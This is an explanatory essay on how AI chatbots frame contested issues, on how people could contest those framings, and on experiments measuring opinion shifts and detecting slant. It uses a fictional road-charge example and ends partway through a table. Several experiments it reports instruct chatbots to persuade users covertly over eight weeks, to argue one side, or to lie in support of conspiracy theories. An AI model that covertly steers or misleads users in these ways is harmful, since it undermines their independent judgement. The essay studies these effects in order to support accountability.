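# Contesting how AI systems frame issues: mechanisms, rights and evidence

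## What is framing, and what does it mean to contest it?

Framing is the selection, emphasis and wording that present an issue as being about one thing rather than another. Psychologists and communication scholars have studied it for decades in news reports, political speeches and survey questions. AI systems such as chatbots also frame issues in their answers. A chatbot's answer to a question about a tax or a school reform includes some considerations and leaves out others, even when every sentence in it is true.

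Contesting a framing means challenging that choice of what to include and stress, and getting some response. People have most reason to do so on contested questions, where informed people differ in their values or priorities as well as about the facts. On such questions a frame can have a slant, meaning that it tends to favour one side. Every answer leaves something out, and people on different sides will list different omissions, so a claim of slant always depends on some stated measure.

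### Equivalent wordings and different emphases

The classic demonstration of framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most (72%) chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes restated as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme.

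The arithmetic is the same in both versions. If 400 of 600 people die, 200 live, and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 also saves 200 on average. The wording changes the baseline. "Saved" sets it at 600 deaths, so 200 survivors count as a gain, while "die" sets it at zero deaths, so 400 deaths count as a loss. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to accept it when choosing between losses.

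In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This broader definition covers most political framing, which does not involve two wordings of one number. A frame can define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though it need not do all four. In Entman's example, US news during the cold war treated foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy.

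On this account, what a text leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman wrote that American news before the Gulf War presented a real dispute between going to war soon and trying sanctions first, with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was not part of that dispute, and critics who raised it had little chance of influencing policy. A text can therefore report two sides fairly even when both share a frame.

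*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes equivalency framing from emphasis framing. Equivalency framing uses different but logically identical descriptions, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment. Emphasis framing directs attention to different considerations, as when one report treats a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety.

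The distinction affects what, if anything, is wrong with a frame. A person who likes a policy described as "95% employment" and dislikes it when it is described as "5% unemployment" is inconsistent, because nothing relevant has changed. A person who would allow the rally when thinking about speech, but ban it when thinking about safety, is responding to two considerations that both count. Druckman concluded that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way, with some isolated exceptions. If he is right, someone who objects to an emphasis frame has to name the missing consideration and argue that it should be included, because logic alone cannot show that the frame is wrong.

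Some cases fall between the two. Druckman recounts a survey in which 36% of Americans would let reporters from Communist countries work in the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Both groups got the same question, but the earlier one had brought even-handedness to mind. Conversations with a chatbot also have earlier turns, so a single answer may not contain everything that frames it.

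### Three true answers about a road charge

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should charge drivers to enter its centre. The city is fictional and so are its figures. It proposes a charge of €6 per weekday, and it has published a study whose findings nobody disputes:

- Traffic entering the centre would fall by 15%, and a typical bus trip across it would take 34 minutes instead of 40.
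- Nitrogen dioxide, an exhaust gas that inflames the lungs, would fall by 10% on central streets and rise by 4% along the ring road. Six schools stand inside the charging zone.
- One in five people who drive into the centre for work is low-paid. Over 22 working days the charge comes to €132, which is about 7% of a monthly take-home pay of €1,900.
- Seven in ten low-paid people who work in the centre already travel by bus or train.

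The chatbot could give any of three short answers. One concerns congestion:

> Drivers entering the centre hold up one another and the buses behind them. The charge would cut incoming traffic by 15%. A typical bus trip across the centre would take 34 minutes instead of 40.

One concerns fairness to low-paid drivers:

> One in five people who drive into the centre for work is low-paid. A driver who takes home €1,900 a month would pay €132 of it, or about 7%. A driver who takes home €7,000 would pay the same €132, which is less than 2%.

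And one concerns air quality:

> Cars emit nitrogen dioxide, a gas that inflames the lungs. The charge would cut its level on central streets by 10%. Six schools are inside the zone.

None of the three recommends anything. Entman's four functions show how much a reader can nonetheless take from each.

| Answer | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Slow journeys | Too many cars | Drivers delay everyone else | Introduce the charge |
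| Fairness | An unequal burden | A flat fee | Those with least give up most | Reject the charge or exempt low earners |
| Air quality | Polluted streets | Exhaust | Drivers endanger children | Introduce the charge, perhaps with higher rates for dirtier cars |

A fact-checker who compared the three answers with the study would find support for all nine sentences. This check would not examine why each answer contains its three sentences rather than three others. The congestion answer leaves out the 7% of pay. The fairness answer leaves out the larger group of low-paid workers who ride the buses and trains, some of whom would get home sooner. The air-quality answer leaves out the ring road, so a reader has no prompt to ask who lives beside it. An answer could also use equivalency framing by saying that the charge leaves 85% of traffic in place instead of saying that it cuts traffic by 15%.

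Adding the missing facts may not be enough to change the answer's frame. Entman argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame. He distinguished between scattering opposing facts through a story and making a second interpretation equally easy to see. If the chatbot added a clause about low-paid drivers to the end of the congestion answer, the answer would still be about traffic. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on its audience, so experiments are needed to measure how much any of these versions would influence a reader.

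### Contestability began with decisions

The idea that people should be able to contest what a machine produces developed around automated decisions, and the standard example is a refused loan. *Your bank refuses to give you a loan*, from Luxembourg's data-protection authority (CNPD), advises customers to ask for an explanation, state their point of view and, if necessary, contest the refusal. The legal basis is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, which concerns decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

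In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) used 65 submissions to the Australian government about its AI ethics framework to work out what the procedure might involve. Someone first has to learn that a decision exists and that they can challenge it. They then need an explanation that gives them grounds for a complaint, and a pathway for taking it to a review, either inside the organisation or before an outside body such as an ombudsman or a court. The review produces a new outcome, which may itself be open to challenge.

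In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formally define what a person asserts when they complain about a decision. Suppose that, by a bank's own principles, the correct decision, *d\**, is to lend to applicants who would repay and refuse those who would not. The bank cannot observe who would repay, so its model estimates the probability of repayment from the data on file. The bank's actual decision, *d̂*, is to lend only if that estimate exceeds a threshold. In the strongest sense, a decision is contestable when *d̂* ≠ *d\**, as when the bank turns away someone who would have repaid. This differs from what computer scientists call recourse, where the applicant accepts the refusal as correct and asks what they could do to get a loan, such as pay off another debt.

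Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead the bank to reverse its decision. The evidence may show that other models with equal support give a conflicting prediction for the same applicant, that the file contains wrong information, or that the bank neglected a fact that would overturn the decision.

### What is missing when the object is an answer

The formal definition depends on *y*, but the road-charge question has no *y*, because no later event will show that the city's proposal was really about congestion. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside disputes about the decision-maker's own norms, such as whether a school should penalise the use of AI in exams at all. Disputes over framing are very often of this kind. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same gap when they compared frames to views of a mountain range. A traveller who sees first one peak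 and then another as the taller knows that one impression must be wrong, and a surveyor could say which, but choices have no equivalent of the true height.

The three kinds of evidence therefore do not all count against a chatbot's answer as they do against a loan decision. A wrong figure calls for a correction in either case. A neglected fact, such as the extra pollution on the ring road, is a reason to add to the answer but seldom to withdraw it. The difference is largest for conflicting models. If two equally good models disagree about one borrower, the bank's refusal looks arbitrary, but if two equally good chatbots frame the road charge differently, the disagreement shows only that more than one frame was available.

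Answers also lack the records that come with a decision, such as a bank's letter and file. A chatbot's answer usually appears on one person's screen, where nobody else can check it. Another user who asks in different words, or whose earlier conversations the system remembers, may get the air-quality version and see nothing to complain about. The first user may never see the same text again, so a correction issued a month later may reach nobody who read the original. Mitra (2021), in *Provocation*, met related difficulties in proposing to extend contestability from predictions to search engines, recommendations and other language systems. These systems change continually, and several groups with different interests use the same one.

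A refused loan is also a definite loss to a particular person, while one answer about a road charge does very little to anyone. Any damage from framing probably accumulates over many answers. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 real disputes over AI systems and found that diffuse or cumulative harms appeared harder to contest. When an algorithm set British school-leavers' A-level grades in 2020, the harm was immediate, its source was obvious and the government had an alternative available. That dispute ended within the year. The complaint that Workday's hiring software discriminated against applicants concerned thousands of people and many separate employers, and the paper lists it as unresolved.

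### Four requirements

The loan procedure is still a usable outline if we adapt its steps to framings, which have no correct version. A framing is contestable to the extent that someone can notice it, compare it with another, object to it through a channel, and see the objection have an effect.

**Notice.** A rejected borrower knows about the rejection, but someone who reads the congestion answer may not realise that the question had other sides. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are normally unaware of alternative frames and of how those frames might affect their preferences. A general warning that answers can be one-sided would meet the notice requirement only weakly, because the reader still would not know what this particular answer covers and what it leaves out.

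A second frame can provide much of the grounds for challenging a framing, as the explanation does in a loan dispute. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two money gambles as separate decisions. The most popular pair of choices, which 73% picked, was strictly worse than a pair that only 3% picked. When the researchers added up each pair and presented the totals, all 86 respondents chose the better one. In the disease problem, however, seeing both wordings exposes the inconsistency without settling which preference to keep. The road charge is more like the disease problem, because a reader who sees all three answers learns what each one omitted but still has to decide how much six minutes on the bus matter against 7% of a low wage.

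The objector needs a **channel** to someone or something able to act. Mitra suggests four kinds of question that a contestable system should let people ask. In the example, the user could ask why the answer led with traffic, why it did not mention the ring road, what it would have contained if the user had asked about health, and how to get an answer that covers wages. A box for typing these questions may not be enough. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study of public AI, cites the argument that contestability needs a real exchange between the people a system affects and the people who control it. The chatbot can rewrite its answer immediately, but only the company behind it can change how it answers everyone else.

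According to several of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed, a right to complain is worth little without redress. For a loan decision, the natural redress is reversal. Contesting a framing also needs a consequence, which could be a revised answer, a second frame beside the first, a change in later answers, or a refusal with reasons that the objector can dispute. A reasoned refusal counts because some objections are bad, and a system that gave way to all of them would only tell each user what they already believed. Politeness does not count. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of 32,340 responses from 14 models, apologies accompanied unchanged claims as often as revised ones.

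Some of these requirements can be met while others are not, even where the law is strong and the harm is plain. In Idaho, people who relied on the state's Medicaid programme for care challenged a formula that had cut their budgets. According to Pi and colleagues, the state called the formula a trade secret, so the plaintiffs argued that they had been denied any meaningful chance to contest the cuts. They won, and in 2017 they secured a court-mandated replacement for the formula. Fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully put the replacement in place.

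### The user and everyone else

A user and a third party are in very different positions under these requirements. The user has the text on the screen, can ask for another version and can object in the next message. The consequence is limited, though, because any improvement appears in the user's own conversation and the next person to ask may get the old frame. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability to include influence over a system's future decisions, and warn that individual grievances may fail to address systemic harm unless something aggregates them.

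Low-paid drivers are third parties to the road-charge answers, described in the fairness answer but omitted from the congestion answer. They see neither unless they ask the question themselves, and even then the answer they get might differ from the one other residents read before a vote on the charge. They therefore do not meet the first requirement, and the lack of a channel hardly matters until someone has noticed a pattern.

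Organisations can do some of this work for them. Pi and colleagues found that individuals tend to complain when a system has caused them a tangible loss. They found that public-interest groups also act for whole populations whose harms are diffuse or hard to trace, by going to regulators, coordinating cases or running campaigns. Some of the Australian submissions proposed letting groups contest decisions on other people's behalf. The Victorian Information Commissioner's office suggested extending the right to people whom an algorithm might affect in the future, whose position is closer to that of a driver whose city has not yet voted.

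Third parties also disagree with one another. A drivers' charity and the parents at one of the six schools could both have good reasons to object to the congestion answer. A revision that opened with the 7% of pay would satisfy the charity but not address the parents' objection.

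## How far does an AI system's framing move people?

The drivers' charity and the parents have a strong reason to contest the congestion answer only if answers like it change what residents think. To measure how far AI systems change opinions, several research teams gave people slanted summaries, writing suggestions or conversations and then asked for their views. The shifts they found vary widely, partly because most of the experiments changed more than the frame.

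### Accurate summaries of two historical events

The experiment closest to the road-charge example is in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,912 American participants each read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and about a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

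One group read summaries from Wikipedia. The other three read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of political opinions drawn from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

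| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal frame | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative frame | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions vary within the groups. It lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. Here the standard deviation was about 0.7 points, so a difference of 0.10 points gives a *d* of 0.14.

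By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, and 0.14 is smaller still. The average would shift by 0.10 if one reader in ten moved one step along the scale and the other nine did not move. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries will be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For the liberal frame, the figure is about 58%.

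The default result is also the least secure of the three. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no reliable effect in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical check moderately supported the absence of an effect in each one. Wikipedia articles also have frames of their own, so the 0.10 measures the difference between two sources, not how far GPT-4o is from a balanced account.

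The comparison between the two requested frames avoids this problem. The same model wrote both versions, both were accurate, and their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The liberal frame moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative frame reliably moved only conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leaning, which may have made those texts less effective examples of conservative framing.

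The study covers two events and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. In further tests without readers, GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing. Participants read prepared texts, whereas real users influence the framing they get by wording their own questions.

### Slanted suggestions while writing

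Slanted text shifted people's attitudes much more when it came as suggestions for their own essays. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words, which they could accept with the tab key. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

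On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments themselves explain only part of the shift. The rest seems to come from writing alongside the tool. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the reason. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, inferred their views from it, or found that the suggested arguments came to mind more easily afterwards.

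About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions moved too. Because this group was self-selected, the result is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, but it suggests that rejecting slanted text is not enough to cancel its influence.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the slanted tool moved towards its side, while those who wrote unaided did not move. For example, Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that after a participant typed "In my view", the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That suggestion contains a conclusion and an argument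 for it, so it goes well beyond a choice of emphasis.

About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced them. The researchers therefore expected a warning to help, but telling participants about the bias did not reduce the shift, whether they were told before writing or immediately afterwards.

### Chatbots that take a side

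In Fisher, Feng and colleagues' (2025) *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, held open-ended conversations with a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They showed the chatbot their first plan, discussed it and revised it.

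Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot took an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans' services. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot added 5.0% to education and cut public safety by 6.6%. All four changes differed reliably from the changes people made after talking to the neutral version, though some changes in the other areas did not.

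In the other task, participants asked about obscure policies such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. Most first asked for information, such as what the policy was, and very few asked for the chatbot's opinion. The conservative chatbot still moved Democrats towards policies that conservatives favour. On policies that liberals favour, even the chatbot instructed to be neutral moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot had no additional effect.

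Fisher and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label the conversations from the budget task, and checked a sample by hand. The three versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority, although the result was close to the usual threshold for significance. They differed clearly in their frames. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. Framing was therefore part of how the slant worked. But 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion of the budget, and a chatbot that recommends more money for veterans is giving advice as well as framing the issue.

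Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested whether framing alone is enough to move people. Their 336 participants rated how much the United States should spend on defence, from 1 to 8, before and after at least six exchanges with a chatbot. Support fell by 0.44 points with a chatbot that favoured cuts and by 0.25 with a neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with one that favoured increases. Only the pro-spending chatbot's effect differed reliably from the neutral one's.

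Wise and colleagues prompted both slanted chatbots to draw on fiscal conservatism and to "persuasively convince" users, one to cut the budget and the other to raise it. The two chatbots therefore differed mainly in the conclusion they argued for, so the prompts do not support Wise and colleagues' interpretation of these results as an effect of framing alone.

The paper also reports a backfire effect, in which people whose values clash with a chatbot's message become more committed to their original view, but most of this looks like ordinary resistance to persuasion. After talking to the anti-spending chatbot, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted higher spending, as did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people is too small to establish an effect. About half of the liberals who talked to the pro-spending chatbot did not move, and only 11% moved in the opposite direction,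 compared with 13% of those who talked to the neutral one.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, people considered an issue in one sitting because a researcher had asked them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead followed 3,160 people who used a chatbot over eight weeks. It randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, but the third group then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

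The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. On the random-pair measure used above, these effects correspond to about 51% and 60%. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because users don't have to sit through an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot.

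### Do the results conflict?

| Study | Treatment | Length | Shift relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Accurate summaries with the model's default frame | One sitting | 0.10 on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.14) |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Slanted suggestions | One essay | Almost 0.5 on a five-point scale |
| Wise and colleagues | A chatbot told to argue for defence spending | One conversation | 0.43 on an eight-point scale |
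| Velez and colleagues, covert | Arguments whenever the policy came up | Eight weeks | 1 percentage point (*d* = 0.034) |
| Velez and colleagues, open | A chatbot that openly tried to persuade | One conversation | 21 percentage points (*d* = 0.36) |

The results are compatible if we account for how much slanted material people encountered. Everyone in the one-sitting experiments read about or discussed the issue in question, whereas in the eight-week experiment, a person who never mentioned the economic policy received no covert argument about it. Even over eight weeks, a person may have spent only a few minutes on any one policy.

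Members of the study's third group came from the same pool and answered the same questions, and their attitudes moved a lot. This helps to rule out the explanation that the questions could not detect a large shift or that the participants were unusually stubborn. The comparison does not show that covert argument is weaker than open argument minute for minute, because the open conversation also focused on the policy throughout.

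The timing of the measurements differs too. Williams-Ceci et al. and Fisher et al. measured opinions straight after the treatment, so neither team knows how long the shifts last, and some could have faded within days.

Which study is the better guide to the road charge depends on how the subject comes up. A resident who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails will rarely see its framing of local transport, and the eight-week result suggests that any influence on that person will be close to zero. A resident who asks the chatbot about the charge on the evening before a vote will see its framing, and is more like Shu and colleagues' readers, for whom the expected shift is small but probably not zero.

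The total effect on a population also depends on whether everyone is pushed in the same direction. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents would partly cancel out, whereas a default slant pushes everyone the same way. Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania can decide an American election. A 1-point shift in one direction could change the result of a very close vote on a road charge, though it would not change the result of most votes. None of these experiments measured votes, and how much slant real accounts contain is a separate question.

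### Frames, arguments and falsehoods

An AI system can change someone's opinion by emphasising some true considerations over others, by supplying arguments and facts the person did not have, or by stating falsehoods. These call for different remedies, since fact-checking deals only with falsehoods.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When the researchers allowed the model to lie, it could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. When they told it to use only accurate information, it became far less able to promote conspiracies. The same rule would not have reduced the shifts that Shu and colleagues found, because their summaries were already accurate.

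Added information probably accounts for much of the effect of openly persuasive chatbots. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that language models persuade by presenting large amounts of relevant evidence clearly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested models instructed to argue for a stance on British adults. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a single written message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for many arguments. The 21-point shift in the eight-week study belongs with these results and is not a measure of the effect of framing.

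At the other extreme, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, changed only the wording. They had a model restate factual claims in five styles, for example by adding that the claim was widely acknowledged or by making it more emotional, while keeping the assertion the same. People then made 2,400 judgements about whether claims were true. The style affected how often they accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on true ones. This design isolates wording well, but it measures belief in claims such as where a musician was born. It provides little evidence about opinions on contested questions, where people disagree about which true claims deserve most weight.

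Among the studies of political opinion, only Shu and colleagues come close to isolating framing, and only in Entman's broad sense, which includes the selection of facts. Readers who knew nothing about the Seattle strike learned about it from whichever summary they received, so the study can't separate the effect of new information from that of emphasis. To separate them, researchers could give every participant all of the city's findings on the road charge and vary only which finding came first and how much space each one got. Any difference in opinion would then come from emphasis. The effect would probably be smaller than 0.31 points, because both groups would have the facts that a one-sided summary would leave out.

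### When warnings help

An experiment by Fisher and colleagues gives some support to the autocomplete study's finding that warnings failed. In it, 54% of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and they moved about as much as those who did not. This evidence is weaker than the autocomplete study's, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias and the groups were small.

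Other experiments have found that warnings can help people resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people, who talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Some first read a general message explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and so to give biased or selective information. The message made them less susceptible to the chatbot's persuasion.

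*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure on 60 British policy issues. A label made little difference. A fuller notice, which told people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showed them its instructions word for word, reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue.

The wording of a warning can also matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments on medical decisions in which people were told either the accuracy of an AI system's recommendations or their risk of error. Both wordings give the same information, which makes this an equivalency frame of the kind Tversky and Kahneman studied. The risk wording did more to stop people from following incorrect advice and picking up the system's bias.

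The light-touch message relies on the theory that people can resist a persuader once they recognise its intention. That theory fits a chatbot arguing for something better than it fits autocomplete, where the slanted words end up in the user's own essay and there is no opponent to argue with. This difference is one plausible reason for the mixed results. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues wonder whether a warning would have to appear beside each suggestion as the user reads it.

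A default slant is harder still to disclose. The fuller notice worked by revealing an instruction to persuade, but GPT-4o wrote its default history summaries without one. Readers shown the entire prompt would have learned only that the model was acting as a historian and teacher. To give a useful warning, a provider would have to measure the slant and then state its direction.

Suppose residents read an accurate warning that the congestion answer leaned towards introducing the charge. They could give the answer less weight, but they would not know how much less, and they would still not have seen what it left out. General distrust also has drawbacks. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, telling people that ChatGPT was politically biased made it less effective at persuading them to give up a misconception.

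Remedies that only disclose bias can therefore help with notice, the first requirement of contestability, and some do not provide even that. They do not give people another frame for comparison or a way to get the answer changed. A notice would be more useful if it named the considerations the answer left out, so that the resident could ask about the ring road before voting.

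## How can anyone show that an answer is slanted?

Somebody has to find the considerations an answer left out before a notice can name them. An objection to the company behind the chatbot also needs these specifics, because a complaint that an answer felt one-sided is easy to dismiss. Readers and researchers look for slant by comparing the answer with things such as a second answer, a source document, the reactions of people on both sides, or a list of the views people hold. The choice of comparison determines which slants they can find.

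### Checking a frame by hand

The easiest method is to work through a list of questions. Project Censored, an American media-literacy organisation, promotes a version for news stories called frame-checking, by analogy with fact-checking. For a chatbot's answer, the first questions can come from Entman's four functions of framing. What does the answer present as the problem, what does it give as the cause, who is portrayed badly, and which remedy seems to follow? The reader can then note which fact comes first, which affected people are left out, and what an opponent would want to add.

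The people missing from the congestion answer include low-paid drivers and those who live beside the ring road. The check takes a couple of minutes, requires no technical access and gives the reader a specific follow-up question for the chatbot.

However, readers mostly find gaps they already half suspect. A resident might think of low-paid drivers unprompted, but only someone who had read the city's study would know that nitrogen dioxide would rise by 4% along the ring road. One answer also cannot establish a pattern, because the chatbot may answer the same question differently next time. An outsider who wants the company to change something has to show that the emphasis recurs.

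### Paired tests

A paired test compares a model's answers to two questions that differ only in side or wording. For the road charge, one question could use the term "clean-air charge" and the other "driving tax". If the answers keep differing over many repetitions, the wording is the likely cause.

The largest recent example is *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models with pairs of questions on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some pairs differed only in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Others differed in their premise. For example, one question mentioned pressure on public services and the other mentioned immigrants' contribution to economic growth. The researchers put each question to each model five times, both as multiple choice and as an open question,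 and placed every answer on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other. Three of the ten models scored the open answers, and on a sample of 200 their scores agreed well with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.85).

Swapping the term moved answers by 0.74 points on average, and changing the premise moved them by 1.14. The scale is four points from end to end, so these shifts cover about 18% and 28% of it. Both shifts were towards the side that the wording favoured.

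Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also counted how often a model changed sides, supporting one position under one term and the opposite position under the other. This happened in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The rate also depends on the method. For the open-weight models, it was 24.0% in multiple choice and 9.8% in open answers, and the open-answer rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers. The share of reversals is therefore much less certain than the direction of the shift, which is well established.

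The result for terms is better evidence than the larger result for premises. "Illegal" and "undocumented" are not exact synonyms, since only "illegal" implies that people broke the law, but the rest of the question stayed the same. The multiple-choice premises were separate statements, and a model can agree, without contradiction, both that immigration strains services and that it helps growth. Part of the 1.14 points may come from agreement with compatible statements.

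A pair alone also does not show which wording changed the model's answer. To find out, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added questions from national election surveys, which avoid openly partisan language. Compared with those questions, wording favouring the side they labelled "pro" moved answers about three times as far as wording favouring the other side. Their design did not allow them to explain the difference.

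On factual questions, a mismatch within a pair proves an error. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 54,756 questions built from 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain and does not know which office to name. The correct legal category is "courts", and the questions include "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Others ask about a wrong category, "consumer". Under the strictest score, a model passes a case only if it answers every version correctly. Nine open models often had good average accuracy but a strict score near zero. The road charge has no correct category, so a mismatch there shows inconsistency without identifying the faulty answer.

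These tests check whether a model follows the user's wording too closely. A model that ignores the wording could still favour one side every time. To catch that, a tester can make opposite requests, such as the best case for the charge and the best case against it, and compare the quality of the answers. Neither kind of pair reveals an omission that both answers share. Both cases could ignore the ring road, for example, much as both sides of the Gulf War debate in Entman's example ignored negotiation.

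### Comparing a summary with its source

When a chatbot summarises a document, the document itself offers a way to find omissions. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. A further model labelled every original and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The score is a simple fraction:

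> Framing change = summaries whose label differs from the original's ÷ all summaries

On average, 21.86% of summaries changed the tone of the source text. Almost all the changes in the news interviews were to or from neutral, and fewer than 1% of summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse. A labelling mistake on a borderline text would look the same as a small change in tone, so the true rate may be lower. The models tested were GPT-3.5 and three small open models, all several generations old.

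Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries changed the emphasis of the original. They divided each original into thirds and scored how similar the summary was in meaning to each part. About 6% of summaries were clearly closer to the opening than to the middle.

Tone is a rough proxy for framing. The congestion answer and the air-quality answer both favour the charge, so replacing one with the other would change the frame completely and probably leave the label at "positive". Listing the source's findings and ticking off those that appear in the summary works better. The city's study has eight findings if we split its bullet points into separate facts:

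| Finding | Congestion | Fairness | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming traffic falls by 15% | ✓ | | |
| A bus trip takes 34 minutes instead of 40 | ✓ | | |
| Nitrogen dioxide falls by 10% on central streets | | | ✓ |
| Nitrogen dioxide rises by 4% along the ring road | | | |
| Six schools stand inside the zone | | | ✓ |
| One in five people who drive in for work is low-paid | | ✓ | |
| The charge takes about 7% of a low wage | | ✓ | |
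| Seven in ten low-paid workers already use buses or trains | | | |

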